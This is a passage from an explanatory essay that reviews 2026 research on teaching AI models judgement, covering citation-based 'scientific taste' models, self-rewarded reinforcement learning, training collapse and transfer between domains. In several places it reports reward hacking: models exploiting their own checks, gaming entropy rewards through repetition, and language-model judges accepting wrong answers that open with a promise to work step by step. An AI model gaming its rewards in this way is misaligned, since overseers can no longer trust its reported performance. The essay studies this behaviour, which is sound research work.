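Citations come from a much larger group of judges. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. Each pair contained two papers from the same field, published around the same time, one with far more citations than the other.

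A language model read the titles and abstracts of two papers, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. It earned a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the tests, the researchers showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a prediction as correct only if the model was right both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| Test of the 30-billion-parameter model | Before training | After training |
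|---|---|---|
| Papers like those in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, which is too close to 82.7% to show which model is better. Some of the improvement in the smallest models probably came from learning to answer consistently. One model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3%, far below chance, to 61.9%.

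The accuracy on 2025 papers is good evidence that the model had learned more than a list of famous papers, especially since the gains held for papers published after the original models were released. The model also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same academic or about similar topics, so it wasn't relying only on well-known names or popular subjects.

To test performance on unseen fields, Tong and colleagues trained a separate version only on computer science. It improved by 3.4 percentage points in mathematics, 6.5 in physics and 7.2 in the remaining fields, compared with 9.8, 16.8 and 13.5 for the version trained on all fields. Training on computer science alone therefore produced roughly a third to a half of the benefit.

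Choosing between the papers in each pair was easier than many real decisions, because the researchers left out pairs with similar numbers of citations. They also included only research that someone had finished and written up. A funder has to choose between close competitors before the work begins, and some of the projects will never produce a paper.

### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of their judge to train a model that proposes research. The model read a highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of four, an idea that beat two of the other three would earn 2/3.

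The larger of two proposers wrote a better idea after training than before in 81.5% of comparisons, according to a majority of three other language models. The figure was 83.0% with papers published after those used in training.

But the researchers also trained the same proposer using an ordinary language model as the judge, without training that judge on citations. The proposer then won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time on the two sets of papers, whereas an unchanged proposer would win about 50%. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from training with an ordinary judge, and citations accounted for the rest.

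Nobody carried out the proposed research. The three models that chose the winners may be biased towards the same features as the judge used in training, such as a confident title or a fashionable method. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact.

### One scientist's taste

Citations combine the choices of thousands of people, who may disagree. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn the preferences of individual researchers. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, then estimates how much each researcher cares about each one.

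Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than proposal B on novelty but one point lower on generality. A researcher who gives both criteria a weight of 1 would prefer A, because 2 − 1 is positive. A researcher who keeps novelty at 1 but gives generality a weight of 3 would prefer B, because 2 − 3 is negative. Fixed weights can't express every preference, so the system also learns rules that apply only in certain situations.

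Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals for the system to learn from, and another 10 pairs to test it. The score gave more weight to choices the researchers were confident about, and the system again had to give the right answer with each pair shown in both orders. Fan and colleagues' system scored 0.693, and the best competing method scored 0.642.

However, the system scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about the individual researchers, using only its model of what researchers in general prefer. Personalising it added 0.013, about the weight of one comparison in a test of 70. The researchers had different tastes, and two of them made opposite choices about the same pairs. But such a small gain is very weak evidence that 15 comparisons are enough to learn those tastes.

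The general model was trained using evidence of what happened after each proposal. A "teacher" model received this evidence, including later papers and citations, and used it to correct the written criteria of a "student" model that received only the proposal. If a proposal had received a high novelty score based on unsupported claims, for example, the teacher might change the criteria to require better evidence of novelty. In a test with a smaller model, removing the later evidence lowered the accuracy of the general preferences from 0.667 to 0.533.

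This is a promising way to use late results to improve early judgements. But a panel of language models, given the later evidence, supplied the correct answers for that test, so the test measured agreement with the panel's verdicts, not whether the research had succeeded.

### Verdicts about value and verdicts about fact

People's verdicts are the right training data for teaching a model what those people value. Reward models are meant to learn this from people's choices, which Agrawal and colleagues assumed AI systems had no way to do. If one physicist prefers novelty and another prefers generality, neither has to be mistaken, and no later result would show which of them was right. A foundation could reasonably use choices made by its trustees, or by farmers, to teach a model how much a slightly better crop test matters compared with a cure.

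Whether a cure exists doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, and a model trained on opinions about it can inherit their mistakes. Suppose each expert rates a project out of 100 with a random error of typically 10 points, and all of them also overrate established laboratories by 5 points. If $b$ is the shared error, $\sigma$ the typical random error and $n$ the number of experts, the typical error of their average rating is

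$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

This is about 11 points for one expert, 5.4 for 25 and 5 for a million, so collecting more verdicts can't remove the shared error.

Citations also measure attention, which a paper may get because it is controversial or because it introduced a convenient dataset. A better crop test might help thousands of farmers without getting many citations, because those farmers don't write papers. Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers get few citations at first, and that their comparisons can't remove every bias in citations.

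### Does agreement among experts carry information about outcomes?

A defender of these methods could reply that experts agree for good reasons. They have seen how earlier projects turned out, and they can recognise some problems in advance, such as a trial with too few patients to detect an effect. If 25 experts were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 85% of the time. Citations may contain even more information, because most come after other researchers have had a chance to use the work. A method that fails in every laboratory that tries it should eventually lose its users.

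This is plausible, and citations probably reflect scientific value to some extent. But the 85% figure assumes that the experts make independent mistakes. If all 25 relied on the same misleading sign, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Experts in fields with poor feedback can also do little better than chance, as Tetlock's political forecasters did.

Tong and colleagues' success with review scores fits both explanations. Reviewers and the researchers who cite papers may both recognise good research, or they may follow the same fashions, since they are often the same people.

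The reply is also stronger for choosing between existing applications than for training a model to write new ones. A verdict that is right 70% of the time helps someone choose between two applications, but a model rewarded by the same judge may learn to write the kind of application that judge overrates, as the models trained on rubrics did.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need verdicts and independent outcomes for the same projects. Several foundations could ask a large panel of experts to compare pairs of applications, then fund a random selection, including some the panel disliked. Random funding matters because praise attracts money and good staff, which could make the panel's verdicts come true. Years later, assessors who didn't know the verdicts would judge the results. Researchers could train one model on experts' verdicts and another on the outcomes of earlier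 projects, then test both on these pairs.

A better test than accuracy alone is whether the model disagrees with the panel more often when the panel is wrong. Suppose the panel was right about 700 pairs out of 1,000. A model that copied the panel perfectly would also score 70%, without having learned anything beyond the panel's verdicts. If a model disagreed on 10% of pairs whether the panel was right or wrong, its disagreements would be unrelated to the panel's mistakes. If it disagreed on 30% of the pairs the panel got wrong and 10% of those it got right, it would correct 90 mistakes and make 70 new ones, for an accuracy of 72%. That small improvement would be evidence that the model had learned something about outcomes that the experts had missed.

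A quicker version could use published findings that other laboratories have tried to reproduce, provided that researchers chose them without regard to fame. They could then check whether a model trained on citations favoured the findings that were successfully reproduced. This might take a year or two instead of ten, but it would test only whether the findings were true, and a true finding about a crop disease can still be useless to a farmer.

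## Can a model learn from its own assessment of its answers?

Human verdicts and rubrics provide feedback sooner than outcomes do, but people have to supply the verdicts, and a judge has to apply the rubrics. Letting the model grade its own answers takes less human work. It can provide any amount of feedback without anyone knowing the right answer, but the model's assessment of an answer comes from the same training as the answer.

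### Certainty and agreement

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide the rewards a model can take from its own output into two families. *Certainty rewards* use the probabilities that a language model calculates for each possible next word. One common measure of its uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$. If the model gives two words a 50% chance each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them a 99% chance, the entropy is only 0.06. The reward is higher when the average entropy of an answer is lower.

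With *majority-vote rewards*, the model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Both families assume that a model is more likely to be right when it is certain or consistent. This assumption is often reasonable in mathematics, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong and they rarely all lead to the same number.

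### Ten attempts at one question

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 14 six times, 12 three times and 15 once. The table shows the advantages under GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same question.

| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage | If 14 is right | If 12 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 1 | +0.82 | Strengthens the right answer | Strengthens a wrong answer |
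| 12 | 3 | 0 | −1.22 | Weakens a wrong answer | Weakens the right answer |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | −1.22 | Weakens a wrong answer | Weakens a wrong answer |

The rewards are the same in both cases, so training makes 14 more likely whether or not it is right.

He and colleagues work out where this leads. If the leading answer has probability $p$, the best response to one round of rewards is to raise it to

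$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p},$$

where $k$ is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. If $k$ is 2, the probability of answering 14 rises from 60% to 75%, then to 86% and 92%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% if the same answer stays in the lead and each update strengthens it. They call this *sharpening*.

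### Why scores can rise

Sharpening can improve a model's score without giving it any new information. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each question 60% of the time, and when that answer is wrong, it gives the right one 30% of the time. If the most common answer is right on 80% of questions, the model initially gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54%, of its attempts right. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most common answer and gets 80% right. If the most common answer is right on only 30% of questions, the same training lowers the score from 39% to 30%.

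In the first case, anyone could have reached 80% without training by asking the model many times and taking the most common answer. But He and colleagues also report results where training did better than this method. They trained a mathematics model on 30 competition questions using its own votes. Before training, the most common of 1,024 answers was right about 51% of the time. After training, single answers were right 68% of the time.

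Thirty questions is a small test, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one changes its answers to the others. In the paper's measurements, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the model misreads one question and drops a minus sign in another, the wrong votes push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. Sound methods help with many questions, so their effects add up.

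Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards. When they reversed 20% at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. They then reversed the same share using a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell to 0.29. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as those caused by a widespread misconception, therefore do much more damage than the same number of random mistakes.

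The model also improved on questions it had not trained on. After a short run of 20 steps, its majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 difficult problems it had previously gotten wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On a larger set of 500 problems, training with votes raised majority accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with known answers raised it to 84.5%.

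### When the gains reverse

He et al. followed much longer runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes worked at least as well as training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. Adjusting the settings delayed this, but even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The model collapsed within 180 steps when the vote was taken over 32 attempts per question, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer.

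Rewarding the model for certainty failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. When the reward was low average entropy, the model repeated itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

Training on 128 or fewer questions remained stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Even training on 32 questions for which the majority answer was almost always wrong improved the model's scores on other tests.

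Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more questions could cause collapse. Take a yes/no question that a model attempts three times, and let $p$ be its chance of answering "yes". The average push towards "yes" is

$$p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Now suppose there are two questions with opposite leanings, and something shifts both slightly towards "yes".

| Chance of "yes" on each question | Push on the first | Push on the second | Total |
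|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | +0.048 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 62% and 42% after the shift | +0.057 | −0.039 | +0.018 |
| 90% and 10% | +0.072 | −0.072 | 0 |
| 91% and 11% after the shift | +0.067 | −0.076 | −0.009 |

When the model is less than about 79% confident, the shift produces a further push in the same direction; above that, the push reverses and the shift shrinks. With more questions, each gets a smaller share of the training and the model stays undecided on it for longer, but the pushes from all of them add to a general habit of saying "yes". Eventually the model may answer "yes" to everything and earn the full reward.

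Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the parameters that shifted all answers together prevented collapse, and restoring them made the network collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted which networks would collapse no more accurately than a rule that always predicted collapse.

### Which models benefit

He and colleagues propose using the collapse as a test. They train a model on its own votes and record the step at which *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match the correct ones, falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with known answers. The test used less than a fifth as much text as the full training did.

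This test requires the right answers, contrary to the paper's claim, because reward accuracy can't be calculated without them. A developer who doesn't have them would need some other sign of collapse. Seven models are also too few to show how reliable the test is.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Training on a model's own certainty made performance collapse in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on about a trillion extra tokens (pieces of text) of mathematics and improved in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B, a more general model, improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output.

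Rahman and colleagues think the difference lies in whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Llama's reward on its training questions rose faster than Qwen's, but its written reasoning in mathematics often didn't justify its correct answers. A language model assessed the reasoning, so the assessments may contain errors, but a further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained a Llama model on worked solutions to 43,500 problems before using majority voting. It then improved, especially if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

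Majority voting succeeded here, but much of what made this possible came from outside the model. Rahman and colleagues had kept only worked solutions whose final answers were correct.

### When checking is easier than producing

A model can also reread an answer and look for mistakes. This may add information that voting can't, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player might have to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25. Finding 25 + 7 × 3 takes some searching, but anyone who can do arithmetic can confirm that it works.

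He and colleagues trained models to solve these puzzles, using each model's checks of its own answers as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding certainty. After about 200 training steps, the checks became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy partly recovered and the model's solutions kept improving. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% of puzzles correct to over 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two sets of checking instructions.

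He and colleagues class these checks as *external* rewards, along with program tests, proof checkers and rewards for predicting unlabelled text. They expect such rewards to keep working as models improve, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable when the proofs get harder. That argument is strong when a separate program does the checking, but weaker when the model does it, since the model can apply the rules of arithmetic wrongly.

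A check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose 12 is the right answer in the earlier example, and the model's check accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An attempt that gives 12 then earns 0.8 on average, while one that gives 14 earns 0.3. Training now favours 12, although twice as many attempts gave 14. In general, if a check wrongly accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $b$ of right ones, the average difference in reward is

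$$1 - a - b.$$

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore require $a + b$ to be less than 1. If the check accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers, the difference is zero, and the model is in the same position as the spam filter that always gets signal A.

The formula assumes the error rates are the same for every answer. But the misunderstanding that led the model to answer 14 may also lead it to accept 14 every time. Training can also teach the model to produce answers that fool the check. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

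Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one for a language model either. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research suggesting that models are often no better at judging their own answers than at producing good ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models frequently changed correct solutions into wrong ones when revising them.

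Facts are different, because a model can't deduce them by following rules. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it. When the researchers replaced the cure in the training text, the models named the new one but still accepted the old one too. The models could neither recall nor recognise a fact when there was too little training text about it.

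### Checking a judgement

Some of the grants officer's work is like checking a sum. A model could draft an assessment, then check whether the budget adds up and whether the trial has enough plants to detect an effect. It could also compare its forecasts with each other. If it gives a 15% chance of a cure within three years and a 10% chance within five, at least one figure must be wrong. These checks add information because arithmetic and probability theory determine the right result, regardless of the model's first answer.

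But a model could pass all of them and still be wrong about the cure. Rereading the application may help it notice a warning sign it had missed if it has learned from earlier projects which signs matter. Without any evidence of which signs matter, it has nothing reliable to check against.

Davidson and colleagues also describe an *aesthetic* gap, in which people recognise great writing they couldn't produce. A model might similarly recognise a better research plan than it could write. This could be useful, but the model's judgement is hard to verify, because there is no objective measure of a good plan until someone carries it out.

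Rewards for agreement also cause a problem when the honest answer is uncertain. Suppose that 12% of searches for cures succeed, and that a model predicts success in 12% of its attempts at the question. Majority voting will reward "it will fail" until the model gives no other answer. Its predictions will be right more often, but they will no longer show the 12% chance of success, which an officer who should fund anything above 10% needs to know. The model could state a probability instead, but voting would then reinforce whichever figure it gave most often, whether that was 12% or 2%.

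### Failures that only the right answers reveal

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that training had gone wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the voting reward kept rising. A developer who had only the voting reward would have thought the model was improving.

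Known answers can also prevent the failure. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the researchers excluded questions on which the majority was wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that providing correct answers for 20% of the questions prevented collapse if the researchers chose those questions carefully, but not if they chose them at random. A foundation could use this approach for applications whose results it eventually learns.

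For the others, it could still notice an obvious collapse, such as a model that writes the same assessment every time. A gradual bias would be much harder to detect. If the model slightly overrated established laboratories in most applications, its mistakes would consistently favour those laboratories, and training could strengthen the bias. Its assessments might remain varied and well written, and they would increasingly agree with each other.

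## Does judgement learned where feedback is plentiful carry over to where it is absent?

If judgement transferred, developers would not need feedback in every field. They could train a model on mathematics and programming, where software can check its answers, and on forecasting, where later events show whether it was right. They could then use it to choose grants or advise a diplomat, even though nobody could score its decisions there.

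Accounts of general intelligence differ on whether such judgement should carry over. If AI models have a single general ability that training can raise, practice at mathematics should also improve a model's advice on grants. Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping processes. If so, practice should help only with what the two tasks share, such as following a long argument. If LeCun and his co-authors are right that all intelligence is specialised, there may be little transfer. Chollet's definition concerns how little experience a system needs in a new field, so it makes no clear prediction about a field that provides none.

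Some parts of good judgement could carry over more easily than others. A programmer learns to test an idea before building on it, and that habit would help a grants officer too. But a programmer who became a grants officer would still have to learn how often small research groups find cures for crop diseases.

### Teaching skills one at a time

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks developers' spending shows that models transfer skills poorly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments, each of which lets a model practise one skill, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that training models this way is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. By AGI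 he means something like a system that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it would not be worth building one training pipeline for a laboratory's macrophages and another for its next small task. A person learns such tasks from experience and a colleague's comments. Patel thinks most jobs involve a hundred tasks a day that need judgement or knowledge of the workplace, and that these tasks change from day to day.

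Patel considers two objections. One is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The other is that the training environments are a step towards an automated AI researcher, which would invent a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

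The spending is good evidence that transfer is incomplete, but it doesn't show that transfer is small. A developer whose model could already do 60% of a task without specific training might still pay to teach it the rest. The macrophage example also involves feedback that exists but is expensive to use. The biologist can correct a trainee because she knows what a macrophage looks like on her slides, but nobody can tell the grants officer whether the cure exists.

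### Are the gaps only a matter of degree?

Patel had made a similar argument in a June 2025 essay, where he compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the teacher's notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that he wasn't sure this method would fail if the notes could run to millions of words, the students could build their own tools, and the teacher could send in the same student in the same mental state as often as she liked.

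Most of Mowshowitz's replies are practical. Patel had complained that a model helping with an essay learns his style after a few paragraphs and forgets it by the next session. Mowshowitz suggests starting each session with earlier examples and retraining the model from time to time. He says long tasks, such as preparing a tax return, can often be divided into parts that someone can check. He also points out that people are expensive to train. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, while few companies have invested anything comparable in a model for one job.

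Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks reinforcement learning could work much like human learning on the job, in which a person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. He guesses that current AI systems are worse at this because they are less reliable at telling whether they have done well, especially when training pushes them to exploit their own checks, and because they learn less from each result. He considers both to be differences of degree and says AI systems are improving at both.

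This is a reasonable reply to Patel, because a laboratory might need to correct a better learner only five times instead of 5,000. It helps less when results are missing. A learner that gets more from each result needs fewer of them, but the spam filter that sees the same signal after every email would learn nothing, however efficient it was. Better self-checking has the same limit, because the model needs some evidence of which signs of success to look for.

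### Learning that never stops

Rich Sutton, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks the main mistake is to stop training before a model starts work. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that keep learning. They explain why in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026).

Their argument starts from the *big world hypothesis* that the world is vastly more complex than any system that has to act in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Any system can therefore have only a rough approximation of the world. It should keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in, which developers can't do for it in advance. Sutton calls training on computer-generated data "a big mistake" because a small program can only generate a small world. When the interviewer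 objected that self-driving cars had learned in simulations, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it. He would like the system to do this itself.

A language model can use new information in its input, but its parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. Javed mentions the coding company Cursor as a partial exception, because it updates some models using data pooled from many users. Updating a model on one example at a time is harder because it tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton thinks this can be solved by giving every parameter its own learning rate, so that most barely change when a new example arrives, and by regularly adding new units with random parameters so that the network can still learn. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch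 with these methods. Sutton has not yet combined them successfully, but hopes to do so within a couple of years.

Sutton and Patel are probably right that a worker who stopped learning after the first day would be a poor one. Continual learning would help the grants officer's model detect that a university had started padding its budgets, for example. But Sutton and Javed want the system to learn from its own experience, and the officer's experience includes no results from the projects she rejects. A model that learned from each grant as she does could stop backing small research groups as easily as she might.

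Sutton also says that no AI system has yet learned its own model of the world and planned with it, at least not using concepts it discovered itself. Programs for Go plan well, but people gave them the rules. Planning with a learned model would matter more for transfer, because a system that understood why crops become diseased might be able to reason about a cure that nobody had tried.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

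Researchers can measure transfer more directly by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

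| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Non-reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0% for reinforcement on the other reasoning tests, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

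Reinforcement on mathematics improved the model's results on every group of tests, while imitation made it much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's internal representations and choice of words less than imitation did, which may explain why the model forgot less. But about 60% of the improvement in the last row came from a single test of conversational questions, on which the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The untrained model may have scored so low because it often failed to answer in the expected form. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

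Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more negative conclusion. They compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models were trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own field, and one coding model gained 24 points outside it.

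Their controlled experiment is more informative. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on subjects that need more general knowledge. The copy trained on mathematics improved by 3.1 points on mathematics and fell by 1.8 points on everything else. Training on mathematics helped somewhat with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with legal, financial and medical questions. The copy trained on general subjects improved at mathematics and got worse at the subjects it was trained on.

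Hu and colleagues think mathematics and programming transfer to each other because both follow strict logical steps, whereas a legal or financial question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Thomson's account better than it fits the idea of a single general ability. But their conclusion that training in one setting doesn't help in different ones is too strong, because when they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, its scores on other subjects improved by 1.4 points.

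The two studies may disagree partly because their models had different prior training. Huan and colleagues used a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length, so it could gain a lot from any training that taught it to work through a question. Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. If this difference matters, reinforcement learning on mathematics may improve a model broadly the first time and much less after that.

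### Does it improve open-ended answers?

All the tests so far had known answers, so they are poor substitutes for giving advice. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 questions each, and varied both the questions and the reward. Some copies were rewarded when a program or a small model found that their final answer matched the reference. Others were rewarded by a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the two conversation tests, another language model compared each copy's answers with those of a standard model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the copy won.

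| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Predicted preference | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | Correct answer | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects | Predicted preference | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
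| Conversation | Predicted preference | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with checked answers produced 45% of the improvement that training on conversation produced on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% of it on Arena-Hard. This is substantial transfer to a task that no program can check. But training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the one trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

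Transfer also worked in the other direction. Conversation training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, and 1,000 conversation questions were enough for most of that gain. The training probably drew out abilities the model already had, since so few conversations could hardly have taught it much mathematics. A mathematics reward may do the same for conversation. If so, transfer would help in fields the model has read a lot about, but not with anything its earlier training left out.

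Yin and colleagues also trained a copy of the model half on mathematics and half on conversation, with predicted preference as the reward for both. It scored 78.6% on mathematics and 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes another project that trains on both kinds of question together. But it also cites DeepSeek-R1's strong creative writing as a sign of transfer, since most of R1's reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. So developers who have some feedback in a field will probably do better using it than relying on transfer.

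These conversation scores measure which answers a language model prefers, not whether people who followed the advice did well. The model that learned to predict citations in computer science also improved in other fields, but that result has the same problem because it shows transfer from one set of verdicts to another.

### How reliable are the gains?

Some of the measured gains may be smaller than they look. Tu and colleagues tested whether models could answer problems from MATH-500, a popular mathematics test, after seeing only the first 80% of each one. Qwen3-14B-Base, the model that Huan and colleagues trained, got 58% right. It got none right on a 2025 competition, which suggests that it had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems. This makes its gains in mathematics harder to interpret, and harder to compare with its gains elsewhere.

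Small tests are noisy too. On the AIME mathematics competitions, different random seeds and settings can change a score by three to five percentage points. Tu and colleagues found that a model reported to score 46.7% got 30.9% under standard conditions. Language-model judges also add error, because changing the wording of their instructions or the order of the options can shift scores by as much as the gains researchers report. Yin and colleagues checked for this with a second judge. It ranked the three copies they retested in much the same order, but the advantage of conversation training over mathematics training on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31 points to 13.

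Bad habits may carry over too, such as DeepSeek-R1's tendency to leave fewer questions unanswered. Imitation may also cause this habit. Tu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only imitated another model's reasoning left 76 factual questions unanswered, while the ordinary version left 2,492. A model with this habit could be a dangerous adviser on grants, where it should often admit that it doesn't know.

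To guard against these problems, Tu and colleagues recommend giving the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts, repeating each test with at least three random seeds, and reporting how often each model declined to answer and how well its confidence matched its accuracy. They also recommend varying the judge's instructions and including at least one test that the models can't have seen.

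### Research as a hard case

Research combines tasks that have quick feedback with tasks that don't. Code either runs or crashes, but it may take months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on both kinds of task. These agents are language models that can use a computer and work for long periods without help. They received the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings they couldn't look up online. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

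One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. They did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to crashed machines and hundreds of experiments, with very little help. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

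The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

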